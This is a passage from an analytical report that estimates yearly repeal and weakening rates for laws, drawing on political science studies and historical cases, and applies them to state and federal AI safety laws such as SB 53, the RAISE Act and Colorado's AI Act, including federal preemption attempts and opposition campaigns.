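Most studies of repeal report the share of laws that lasted a given time, rather than h, the yearly rate of repeal. If a share S of laws is still in force after t years, h averages −ln(S)/t. For example, if 74 percent of laws last ten years, h is about 3 percent.

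### Referendums, programs and landmark laws

The lowest rate comes from ballot measures. Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that voters had approved or rejected since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of those approved were in place, a loss of about 0.2 percent a year.

The rate could have been higher in the early years than the average over a century, but even if all the missing policies had disappeared in their first ten years, the rate for that decade would have been only a little over 2 percent. The true rate for an ordinary statute may be higher for other reasons. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as surviving if some version of it was in place, so a badly weakened law could count as surviving. In some states, including California, legislators also need the voters' consent to change most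 laws that voters have approved, a protection that SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't have.

Just under 40 percent of the policies that narrowly lost were also in place after a century, and many of them had passed in the first few years or decades. The earlier example assumed that a defeated bill has a 5 percent chance of passing in each later year, so 39 percent would become law within ten years. That is probably too fast for a typical policy, so the 2.1 years subtracted in that example would be too large. AI policy may not be typical, since California took only a year to replace SB 1047.

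Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. Political scientist Eric Patashnik summarized their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a program had about a 1 percent chance of being terminated outright and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either ending or changing form. About 15 percent of programs ended within 20 years. Most programs need continued funding from Congress, which can end one by leaving it out of a budget. A law that requires companies to publish safety plans costs a state little, so legislators looking for savings have less reason to repeal it.

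The highest repeal rate is for landmark federal laws. Jordan Ragusa used a legal database to trace a list of such laws from 1951 to 2006 and record formal repeals (*The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"*, LegBranch, 2010). According to the political science site Good Authority, the chance of a repeal rose to about 13 percent per two-year Congress roughly ten years after enactment, then fell to perhaps 3 percent per Congress after 40 years. The 13 percent peak works out to about 7 percent a year.

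But Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed even one of its provisions. He guessed that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, had about 1,300 provisions. He put the chance that a single Congress would remove at least one of them at 52 to 69 percent, depending on who won the next elections, and attributed those high figures largely to the law's size. Congress did remove one in April 2011, a requirement that businesses file tax forms on vendors who sold them more than $600 of goods. That counts as a repeal under Ragusa's definition, even though nearly all of the act remained in place.

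| Laws followed | What counts as the end | Yearly rate | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly approved state referendums (Freitas-Groff) | No version of the policy in place | 0.2% on average over a century; about 2.2% at most in the first decade | 98%; about 80% at worst |
| Federal programs (Berry, Burden and Howell) | Termination | 1% | 90% |
| Federal programs (Berry, Burden and Howell) | Termination or a change of form | 4–5% | 61–67% |
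| Landmark federal laws (Ragusa) | Formal repeal of at least one provision | 7% at its peak | at least 50% |

Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or 1.3 per two-year Congress. Their study helps explain why laws end, but calculating a repeal rate per law would also require the number of major laws in force. The rate would be 1.3 percent a year if there were 50 such laws and 0.3 percent if there were 200.

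*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) examines what makes Congress amend major laws. Amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so even an exact amendment rate would not measure how often laws are reversed.

### How risk changes with age and party control

In Ragusa's curve, the risk of repeal rises for a decade before it falls, which is consistent with Carpenter and Lewis's finding that federal agencies don't simply become safer as they age. The risk rises at first because opponents need time to win elections, and it falls only later because a law takes time to gain defenders. For the same chance of lasting ten years, a law with a rising risk can expect more time in force than one with a constant risk. A constant annual risk of 3 percent gives a law a 74 percent chance of lasting ten years and an expected 8.6 of the ten years in force. If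 the risk instead climbs steadily from zero to give the same 74 percent chance, the expected time is 9.1 years, because most of the reversals come late.

Party control matters more than a law's age. In *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (LegBranch, 2015), Ragusa reported that repeals are most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. For the Republicans who won both chambers in 1994 after decades mostly out of power, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity roughly tripled the estimated probability of repeal. For a majority that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity did not increase that probability.

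Neither California nor New York is likely to have such a majority soon, because Democrats have run both legislatures for years. The Republicans who controlled Congress in 2025 were not newly returned to power in Ragusa's sense, and he expected them to find repeals difficult. But Congress could also override state laws with a preemption bill, which is legally a new law. Ragusa explains in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeals are hard to pass partly because the choice is between keeping the law and having none, which leaves little to trade for votes. The sponsors of a preemption bill can offer a federal standard, money for states, or exceptions for child safety, so this obstacle gives state laws less protection from Congress than from their own legislatures.

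The evidence on bipartisan laws conflicts. Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress amends laws sooner if it passed them under divided government, when the two parties share power. Ragusa found that such laws better resist repeal, at least over long periods. Both could be right, since after a compromise, each party may want to adjust the law's details but not abolish it. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that, according to Ragusa and Birkhead's later book, a law backed by the whole majority party is more likely to face repeal than one backed by half of each party. A funder choosing between a strong bill with one party's votes and a somewhat weaker one with both parties' votes should therefore give the weaker bill a lower h, though these studies don't establish how much lower.

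Federal agency rules are even more exposed to changes of party. Under a 1996 law, a new Congress and president can cancel rules that agencies finished late in the previous administration, and the Senate needs only a simple majority. Congress used this power once before 2017, 16 times in 2017 and 2018, and three times under President Biden, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Half of 2025's public laws are Biden rule killers*. Congress used it 16 more times in 2025. Those cancellations took Congress an average of about 82 days, while the agencies had spent almost four years on each rule, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes the practice. An AI safety requirement that exists only as a federal agency rule should therefore have a much higher h in the year after a change of president than a statute with the same content.

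### Laws that faced a fight after passage

Few of the laws in these studies provoked organized campaigns to remove them. The next table lists laws that did, with the number of years from each law's adoption to its opponents' first major success.

| Rule | Adopted | What opponents obtained | Years | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act | July 1988 | Repeal | 1.4 | Some Medicaid protections for poorer patients and for spouses |
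| Kansas renewable energy standard | May 2009 | Conversion into a voluntary goal | 6.0 | The goal |
| Ohio renewable energy standard | May 2008 | A two-year freeze, then a lower target | 6.1 | A weaker standard |
| Affordable Care Act | March 2010 | End of the penalty for going uninsured | 7.8 | Subsidies, Medicaid expansion, protections for sick people |
| Dodd–Frank Act | July 2010 | Lighter supervision of mid-sized banks | 7.8 | Most of the act, including the consumer finance bureau |
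| Australian carbon price | November 2011 | Repeal | 2.7 | A renewable energy target, later lowered, and a public clean energy bank |
| Cook County soda tax, Illinois | November 2016 | Repeal | 0.9 | Nothing |
| Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits | August 2022 | An early end to the wind, solar and electric car credits | 2.9 | Credits for nuclear power and energy storage, among others |

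The Medicare law shows that a large majority does not protect a law from repeal. It protected older Americans from very high medical bills, and the House passed it by 328 votes to 72. But better-off retirees had to pay a surtax for it before its drug coverage began, and many already had private insurance for the same costs. Their loud protests led the House to vote 360 to 66 for repeal sixteen months after passing it.

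Australia's carbon price charged large polluters for their emissions from July 2012. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition campaigned in the 2013 election mainly on abolishing it, won, and repealed it in July 2014. Abbott's government also tried to close the public clean energy bank created in the same package, but the Senate refused. In 2023, nine years after the repeal, a Labor government restored part of the carbon price's effect by imposing falling emissions limits on large industrial sites. A formula that treats every reversal as permanent would overstate the loss over a period that long.

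Opponents of the Dodd–Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, mostly targeted individual provisions. In 2014 they got Congress to use a large spending bill to remove a restriction on banks' derivatives trading. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was between the two thresholds.

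Soda companies won the repeal in Cook County about two months after the tax took effect, then turned to the states. In California they gathered signatures for a ballot measure that would have made it harder for cities to raise taxes of any kind, and withdrew it in 2018 when the legislature agreed to bar new local soda taxes until 2031. Berkeley and the other cities that already had soda taxes kept them. The loss from that bargain would not appear in a count of repeals, because it consisted of taxes that other cities could no longer adopt. In the formula it belongs in q·F.

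### Why the famous cases mislead

Four of the eight rules in the table were gone within ten years, counting Kansas, where utilities no longer had to comply. That implies a reversal rate of 6.9 percent a year, but the eight are not a representative sample. They are famous because opponents won something, and textbooks seldom cover laws that survive weak attacks.

State renewable energy standards show how much a full count can change the estimated repeal rate. These laws require utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from sources such as wind and solar. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes describes how utilities and their allies attacked the laws in several states and succeeded in some, including Kansas and Ohio. West Virginia repealed its standard in 2015 and Montana in 2021.

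However, about 30 states adopted binding standards, and many later raised their targets. If the laws were about 15 years old on average by 2021, four serious losses over roughly 450 combined years is a rate of 0.9 percent per law per year. This is the best comparison available for a state AI law, because the standards are state laws that impose costs on a few large companies, and those companies organized against them. The count of losses is rough and would be higher if it included smaller exemptions and delays.

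The cancellation rate for agency rules in 2025 also depends on which rules are counted. Congress cancelled 16 of the 47 rules its members targeted, about a third. But federal agencies issue around 3,000 final rules a year, so even if only 1,000 were recent enough to cancel, the new majority cancelled less than 2 percent of the rules it could have.

Opponents also choose targets they think they can beat, which makes their attacks look more effective than they are. Suppose that without a campaign, fragile laws face a 6 percent yearly risk of repeal and sturdy laws face 1 percent, and that opponents attack only the fragile ones, adding 2 percentage points. An observer would see a rate of 8 percent among attacked laws and 1 percent among the rest, and might conclude that the attacks add 7 points, although the true Δh is 2.

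The bias can also run the other way, since opponents have more to gain from attacking a strong law than one that barely affects them. They may spend heavily against a law that survives only because its supporters are equally strong, and an observer would then think the money had achieved nothing. Freitas-Groff's data help a little, because they show that policies that affected more people or had more news coverage before the vote did not last as long, although the difference was not dramatic. AI safety laws get a lot of attention, so their repeal rate is probably somewhat above average.

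### Weakening that repeal counts miss

Counting repeals alone would make many laws look safer than they are. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, point out that new officeholders can also withhold money from a program or pass another law that makes the original irrelevant. Their example is the 1986 tax reform, which removed special tax breaks in return for lower rates. George H. W. Bush might have been expected to protect it, since he was vice president when it passed, but as president he pushed for new corporate tax breaks that undermined it.

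The Affordable Care Act is the clearest example of a law that survived in a reduced form. Republicans in the House and Senate held dozens of votes to repeal it, and their most serious attempt failed in the Senate by a single vote in 2017. Patashnik notes that Congress still removed much of what economists had expected to control costs, including a tax on expensive health plans and a board to restrain Medicare spending. Scheffler (2024) calls such provisions the act's "ghosts" and observes that some were removed before they took effect, several with little public notice. The Supreme Court also weakened the act by letting states refuse its expansion of Medicaid, the insurance program for people with low incomes, and twelve states were still refusing in 2021.

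An estimator can count partial losses as fractions of a reversal, so a law that loses half its value counts as half a reversal. Federal programs in their first decade had about a 3.5 percent chance each year of changing form without being terminated. If one in three of these changes weakens a program, and each weakening removes half of the program's value on average, they add about 0.6 percentage points to a 1 percent termination rate. Both fractions are guesses, which a researcher could improve by reading the amendments to a sample of state technology laws and judging how much value each one removed.

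Agencies can weaken a law even if it is never amended. If California's emergency services office stops reading companies' incident reports, SB 53 remains law but loses much of its value. None of the rates above include this kind of weakening.

### What makes a law last

Whether a law survives depends partly on how it affects the people who could defend or attack it. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* compares reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines, and argues that the lasting ones break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy. For example, Congress abolished the board that had set airline routes and fares, and new airlines built their businesses on open competition. A politician who wanted the old system back would have had to rebuild the board and fight the new airlines.

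Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that a law becomes harder to reverse when its beneficiaries organize and when companies make investments that pay off only if it continues. He expects trouble for laws that spread benefits thinly over many people while imposing large costs on a few groups soon after passage. He also considers interest groups a better guide to a law's future than polls taken when it passes, because groups notice costs and benefits that the public misses.

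AI safety laws fit the vulnerable pattern in one respect. Everyone gains a little safety from them, but nobody can see the catastrophes they prevent, so no group will march to defend them. But they cost companies little, because writing a safety framework and setting up incident reporting is cheap compared with training an advanced model. Once a company has done both, repeal would save it little, especially if another state still requires the same documents. A company that objects to such laws has better reason to seek preemption, which would remove all of them together and prevent stricter ones.

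Advocates can lower h when they draft a bill. A requirement for outside audits would create auditing firms whose income depends on the law. A reporting channel would give a state office a budget and staff to protect. A funder could compare the reduction in h with the extra opposition these provisions provoke before passage.

Expecting a law to be repealed can also make repeal more likely. Maltzman and Shipan argue that companies have little reason to invest in complying with a law they think will soon disappear, and without those investments the law has fewer defenders. A credible threat of repeal can therefore raise h before opponents have won a vote, and reduce the law's benefits in the meantime.

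But investment does not guarantee survival. Shortly after the 2024 elections, Ragusa expected two laws to survive even though they were new and nearly all Republicans had voted against them. One subsidized computer chip factories, and the other, the Inflation Reduction Act, subsidized clean energy. Companies had invested billions because of them, often in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to end the energy credits too soon. The chip subsidies survived, and Congress raised a related tax credit. In July 2025, however, it cut short several of the largest energy credits to help pay for tax cuts. The energy credits cost the Treasury a great deal, which gave the majority a motive to cut them that it would not have with an AI safety law.

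### A range for a contested state law

Congress could override a state AI law, a risk that does not appear in any of the studies. A reasonable h therefore has to combine historical rates of repeal and weakening with a judgment about preemption.

| Part of h, per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal by the state or replacement with a much weaker law | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Smaller weakening, converted into fractions of a reversal | included above | 0.6% | 1.0% |
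| Federal preemption | 0% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| **Total h** | **1.0%** | **3.0%** | **7.0%** |
| Expected years in force, out of ten | 9.5 | 8.6 | 7.2 |

The low figure is based on the rates for repeal of renewable energy standards and termination of federal programs, both close to 1 percent. It suits a law with modest costs in a state where one party is securely in power, provided that Congress stays deadlocked on preemption. A lower figure, closer to the 0.2 percent rate for referendums, would be hard to justify for a law with well-funded opponents.

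The middle figure keeps the same repeal rate and adds the 0.6 points for weakening. It also includes 1.4 points for preemption, equivalent to a 13 percent chance over ten years that Congress overrides the law without a comparable replacement. That chance is a judgment, and no historical series directly supports it.

The high figure combines repeal at nearly the fastest rate the referendum data would allow in a law's first decade with a one-in-three chance that Congress overrides the law. The total equals the peak rate for landmark laws only by coincidence, since Ragusa's count includes the loss of minor provisions. A rate above 7 percent would make sense when a law faces an active repeal campaign in a legislature that has just changed party control, or when a preemption bill with broad support is close to a vote.

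These figures include the opposition that a contested law normally attracts, so an estimator should add Δh only for opposition beyond that. The 3 percent used for h0 in the running example is therefore a better estimate of the total rate than of the rate without induced opposition. If the law produces $20 million of value a year, it is worth about $190 million at the low rate and $144 million at the high one. That $46 million difference is much larger than the effect of the $20 million of opposition spending per Congress considered earlier, which lowered the law's value by at most $6 million. A funder with limited time would gain more from a better estimate of the chance of preemption than from a better estimate of how much opposition spending the law provokes.

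## Which AI rules have been reversed so far

The range of 1 to 7 percent a year for a contested state law comes from laws on other subjects. Governments have been adopting major AI rules for only about three years, too short a time for a dependable rate. But two of the best-known rules are already gone, and Congress and the White House have tried several times to override the states.

### Nine rules in December 2026

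| Rule | Adopted | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Delayed, then replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Partly in force; rules for high-risk systems delayed |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026; under attack in Congress |
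| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Weakened as a condition of signing; takes effect in January 2027; under attack in Congress |
| Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools | Spring 2026 | In force since August 2026; under attack in court |
| Colorado's replacement law | May 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027; enforcement on hold |
| Connecticut SB 5 | June 2026 | First parts in force since October 2026 |
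| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027; under attack in Congress |

Biden's order, which lasted less than fifteen months, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government.

The deadlines in the EU's AI Act are spread over several years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, then due in August 2026, by up to 16 months. EU institutions agreed to a delay in May 2026, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Commission's powers to inspect general-purpose models and fine their developers still began in August 2026, as The Next Web reported. A funder concerned with catastrophic risk therefore lost less from the delay than one concerned with hiring or lending. If the postponed rules account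 for half of the act's value, a 16-month delay loses the equivalent of about eight months of the act's full benefit.

The deal over New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These changes do not count as a reversal because Governor Hochul made them a condition of signing. Illinois then went further than New York on audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

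Minnesota's law bans tools that turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September 2026 the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling leaves the constitutional question largely open, and xAI has appealed.

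### Colorado's AI Act, 2024 to 2026

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, wrote the AI Act alongside a Connecticut senator who was sponsoring an identical bill. Just before the final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said he would veto his state's version. Rodriguez chose to let Colorado go first alone rather than drop his bill, even though Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead. The bill passed by 41 votes to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

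Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI regulation bill on May 17, 2024, but told legislators in a letter that it created a "complex compliance regime" and might harm an important industry. He urged them to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill did not have enough guardrails.

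Some technology companies and trade groups had asked Polis to reject the bill (Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). A week after he signed it, business groups thanked him for his reservations and complained that legislators had not addressed most of the groups' concerns (AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024).

Polis set up a working group to propose revisions. The legislature failed to agree on any in its 2025 session or in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose. It only postponed the law's start date. According to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), Polis also supported the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Colorado's attorney general opposed.

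xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the new start date, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

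The attorney general and xAI agreed to ask the court to pause enforcement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the court's order bars him from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's upcoming request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed that session.

On May 14, Polis signed the replacement, which Rodriguez had also sponsored. Both chambers had passed it by large majorities. It drops the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with requirements for risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people when an automated system played a part in an important decision about them. Someone who gets an unfavorable decision can ask the company to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

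Lawyers disagree about how much protection Colorado lost. Goodwin argues that the new law far from guts the old one. It covers banks and credit unions that the earlier act exempted, and it bars companies from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination to each other, so companies may keep testing their systems to protect themselves in court. Byte Back (2026) calls the new law "far narrower" and notes that it covers only systems that affect the outcome of a decision. Someone who valued the old act for its required risk assessments would count most of its value as lost, while someone who valued people's right to challenge decisions might count less than half as lost.

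Enforcement was still suspended in October 2026, when Colorado's attorney general was preparing a hearing on draft rules for the new law (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

### How much opponents contributed in Colorado

The governor's doubts came fifteen months before the launch of Leading the Future and almost two years before the lawsuit, so neither could have caused them. The act's supporters were not fully satisfied with it either. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Rodriguez, at the signing of the replacement, called the act "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time. The changes followed recommendations from a bipartisan group, and the June start date would have given legislators a reason to settle the matter that spring even if nobody had sued.

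But Polis's doubts were tied to industry pressure. Companies had lobbied on the bill before it reached him, and his letter repeated their warning about a patchwork of state rules. The suit also seems to have mattered, since legislators failed twice in 2025 to agree on a rewrite, then passed one by a wide margin five weeks after xAI sued. The pause in enforcement weakened the position of anyone who hoped to keep the old act by blocking a deal, because the act would not have protected anybody that summer even without a deal.

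Suppose a rewrite was 60 percent likely without organized opposition and 90 percent likely with it. Opposition then accounts for a third of the reversal, and the rest comes from the law's own weaknesses and the governor's views. Those percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why an estimator should not attribute all of Colorado's loss to the backlash term. A governor's request for changes when signing a bill is a sign that h0 is already high.

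If Polis had insisted on the narrower text before signing in 2024, as Hochul did in New York, advocates would have had a smaller win and no reversal.

### Attempts at preemption

The most direct attempt to override state laws was a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Republicans had put it in a large budget bill, and Ted Cruz led the Senate effort. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected.

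House Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump urged Congress to include the language or pass it separately, while Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called it a "poison pill." Congress left it out of the final bill.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of such laws by March 11, 2026, but had not done so by late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Colorado case seems to have been the federal government's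 first attempt under the order to have a court strike down a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

In its March 20 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Colorado had repealed its law seven weeks earlier (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law, and the statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

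Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's June draft bill came closest to a compromise, but it was also the greatest threat to the laws on catastrophic risk. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the draft's three-year override of state laws (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)).

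The sponsors narrowed it and introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

In return, the bill would give the federal government powers that SB 53 does not give California. Large developers would need an annual independent audit, and the largest would have to hire outside experts to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An advocate could therefore value the bill more than the state laws it would override, even after subtracting the value of stricter rules that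 states could no longer adopt.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees that summer had reached a floor vote by mid-September. On November 19, Trahan proposed turning the override into a federal minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text. Much would depend on who decides whether a state law is more protective. If a company could ask a judge to rule on each provision separately, the states might still face years of litigation.

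These failures are weak evidence that preemption is unlikely. Two years without an override would be 97 percent likely if Congress had a 1.4 percent chance of passing one each year, and 92 percent likely if it had a 4 percent chance. The near-unanimous Senate vote is more informative because it shows how far the moratorium was from passing, but senators were rejecting an override with no federal safety standard.

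### What a Democratic Congress changes

*Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. They will decide which bills reach a vote from January 2027, so a federal override that doesn't replace the state laws has little chance for two years. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In June, Axios expected a Democratic House to use the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan bill.

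In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts a stronger federal law with a narrower override in the first few months of 2027. Hashim's early count gave Democrats as many as 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so four Republicans would have to join them. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump could also veto the bill. To overturn a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 29 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

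A deadlock would leave the state laws in place, but the administration could still sue states or withhold grants. Not every Democratic bill would protect the states, either. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained after the election that the debate about AI was populist and "devoid of fact," while the party's progressives want to curb the development of superintelligence. A compromise between Democrats and enough Republicans to pass the Senate could include an override of state laws.

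The election should change the ten-year estimate of the chance of preemption only a little. The middle historical estimate puts that chance at 1.4 percent a year. If it falls to zero for two years and then returns to 1.4 percent, the ten-year total drops from 13 to about 11 percent. This adds about $4 million to the value of a law worth $20 million a year. The election matters more to someone who expects the most dangerous period for AI to come before 2029.

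### Which cases belong in the sample

How long executive orders last is a poor guide to how long statutes last, because a new president can revoke an order with a signature. If the presidency changes parties at half of all elections and the new president always revokes such orders, their reversal rate is about 17 percent a year. A funder can use that rate to assess a campaign for an executive order, but not a campaign for a state law.

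Colorado's act is harder to leave out because it was a state law on AI, and companies and the federal government attacked it with methods they could also use against SB 53. The free speech claim might apply to SB 53, which also makes companies publish statements about their systems, but the discrimination claim would not. Colorado's act also had many more potential opponents, including local businesses that legislators knew, because it affected employers, lenders and hospitals throughout the state, while SB 53 applies to a few large developers.

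Connecticut offers some reason not to generalize from Colorado, even to other broad AI laws. In May 2026, CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, asked Governor Lamont to veto SB 5. He signed it, although two years earlier he had threatened to veto a bill closely resembling Colorado's act.

### Updating the historical rate

An estimator can combine these cases with the historical evidence by treating the history as if past laws had been reversed twice in 66.7 combined years on the books, which gives the middle rate of 3 percent a year. With so few reversals, a standard statistical model (a gamma distribution) gives a 90 percent probability that the true rate is between about 0.5 and 7 percent, which is close to the historical range.

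The eight AI laws in the table, leaving out Biden's order, had been on the books for a combined 8.7 years by early December 2026, with one reversal. Adding them to the historical count gives:

h = (2 + 1) / (66.7 + 8.7) = 4.0 percent

| AI rules included | Reversals | Combined years | Updated h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.0% |
| All nine rules | 2 | 9.9 | 5.2% |
| All except Biden's order | 1 | 8.7 | 4.0% |
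| All except Biden's order and both Colorado laws | 0 | 6.1 | 2.7% |
| Only SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.9% |

Leaving out Colorado lowers the annual reversal rate from 4.0 to 2.7 percent. For a law that produces $20 million of value a year, that difference is worth about $10 million over ten years. Counting Colorado as half a reversal, because the new law keeps some of the old protections, gives 3.3 percent. About 3 percent is still the best estimate for a law on catastrophic risk, since the three most similar laws have had little time to be reversed.

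The result also depends on how much weight the history gets. Someone who thinks AI politics has no precedent could count the history as one reversal in 33.3 years, which gives a rate of 4.8 percent with Colorado and 2.5 percent without it.

Even 4.0 percent may be too high for an ordinary AI law, because the table contains mostly rules that attracted national attention. CCIA counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025. By December 2026 those laws had probably been on the books for almost 200 combined years, so three reversals among them would mean a rate of only about 1.5 percent a year. But many of these laws cover narrow subjects that no company would spend much to fight, so a useful count would have to separate them from laws that impose duties on AI developers.

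## Effects on later wins

Reversal rates describe only laws that already exist. Opponents can leave SB 53 in force and still stop another state from passing a similar law. That loss belongs in q·F, where q is the fall in the chance that other safety rules pass and F is the value of those rules.

Even a small q matters, because F can be much larger than the value of any one law. In the earlier example, $20 million of opposition spending in every Congress took at most $6 million off the value of the law that provoked it. With $500 million of other rules at stake, a q of 1.2 points would also take off $6 million.

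But opponents can't prevent a rule that would never have passed, so q can't exceed the chance that a rule would have passed without them. Suppose that rules not yet adopted have a 12 percent chance of adoption on average. The running example's q of 5 points would then mean that the opposition to a single law stops about four in ten of the rules that would otherwise have passed, which is a lot to expect. Opposition could do more harm to existing rules, since most of them would survive without it.

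### How opposition to one law affects the next

Most voters favor AI rules, but opponents can attack a bill's sponsor over other issues. Leading the Future's advertisements accused Alex Bores of "enabling ICE", the federal immigration agency, because he had once worked for the data company Palantir, according to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*. Before the advertisements appeared, Bores guessed in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that they would have little to do with policy. A legislator with any weak point on their record therefore takes a risk by sponsoring even a popular bill, and may decide to work on something else.

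Other sponsors may go ahead but accept weaker text to avoid a fight. Governor Hochul's cuts to the RAISE Act fit this explanation, since they came about a month after Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. But she took the weaker wording from SB 53, so that earlier win may have limited the RAISE Act even without pressure from opponents. Someone valuing SB 53 could count that loss in q.

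Defending old rules also uses up money and time that could have gone toward winning new ones. Neyman rated donations to Bores at 25 times the value of donations to standard AI safety charities, encouraging donors to move money from those charities to Bores. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes unusually large direct donations from Anthropic employees to candidates such as Bores and Scott Wiener. Some of that money might otherwise have paid for research or campaigns in other states. An estimator can count the lost work in B or in q, but not in both.

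The opponents' organization can also outlast the fight that created it. A week after Bores lost, Leading the Future's main committee still had $31.5 million after transferring $10 million to each of two affiliates, according to Axios. It also had staff, donors and a nonprofit that was offering social media personalities $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. The sponsor of the next safety bill will face opponents who can start work immediately.

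### Reports that legislators are afraid

Leading the Future came close to announcing deterrence as its goal in November 2025, when it promised to oppose other policymakers who played "political games" with AI. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* quotes Bores's campaign as saying that the group's founders wanted to "make an example" of him so that no politician would try to regulate AI again. The campaign was using that threat to win support, so it had reason to make it sound as alarming as possible.

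An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) gave a less partisan version. She argued that one junior member of Congress would hardly affect AI law in the next couple of years, so the super PACs were mostly sending a message to other candidates. She expected whichever side won to use its victories as a threat. If so, Public First can also frighten legislators, including some who might otherwise have voted to override state laws.

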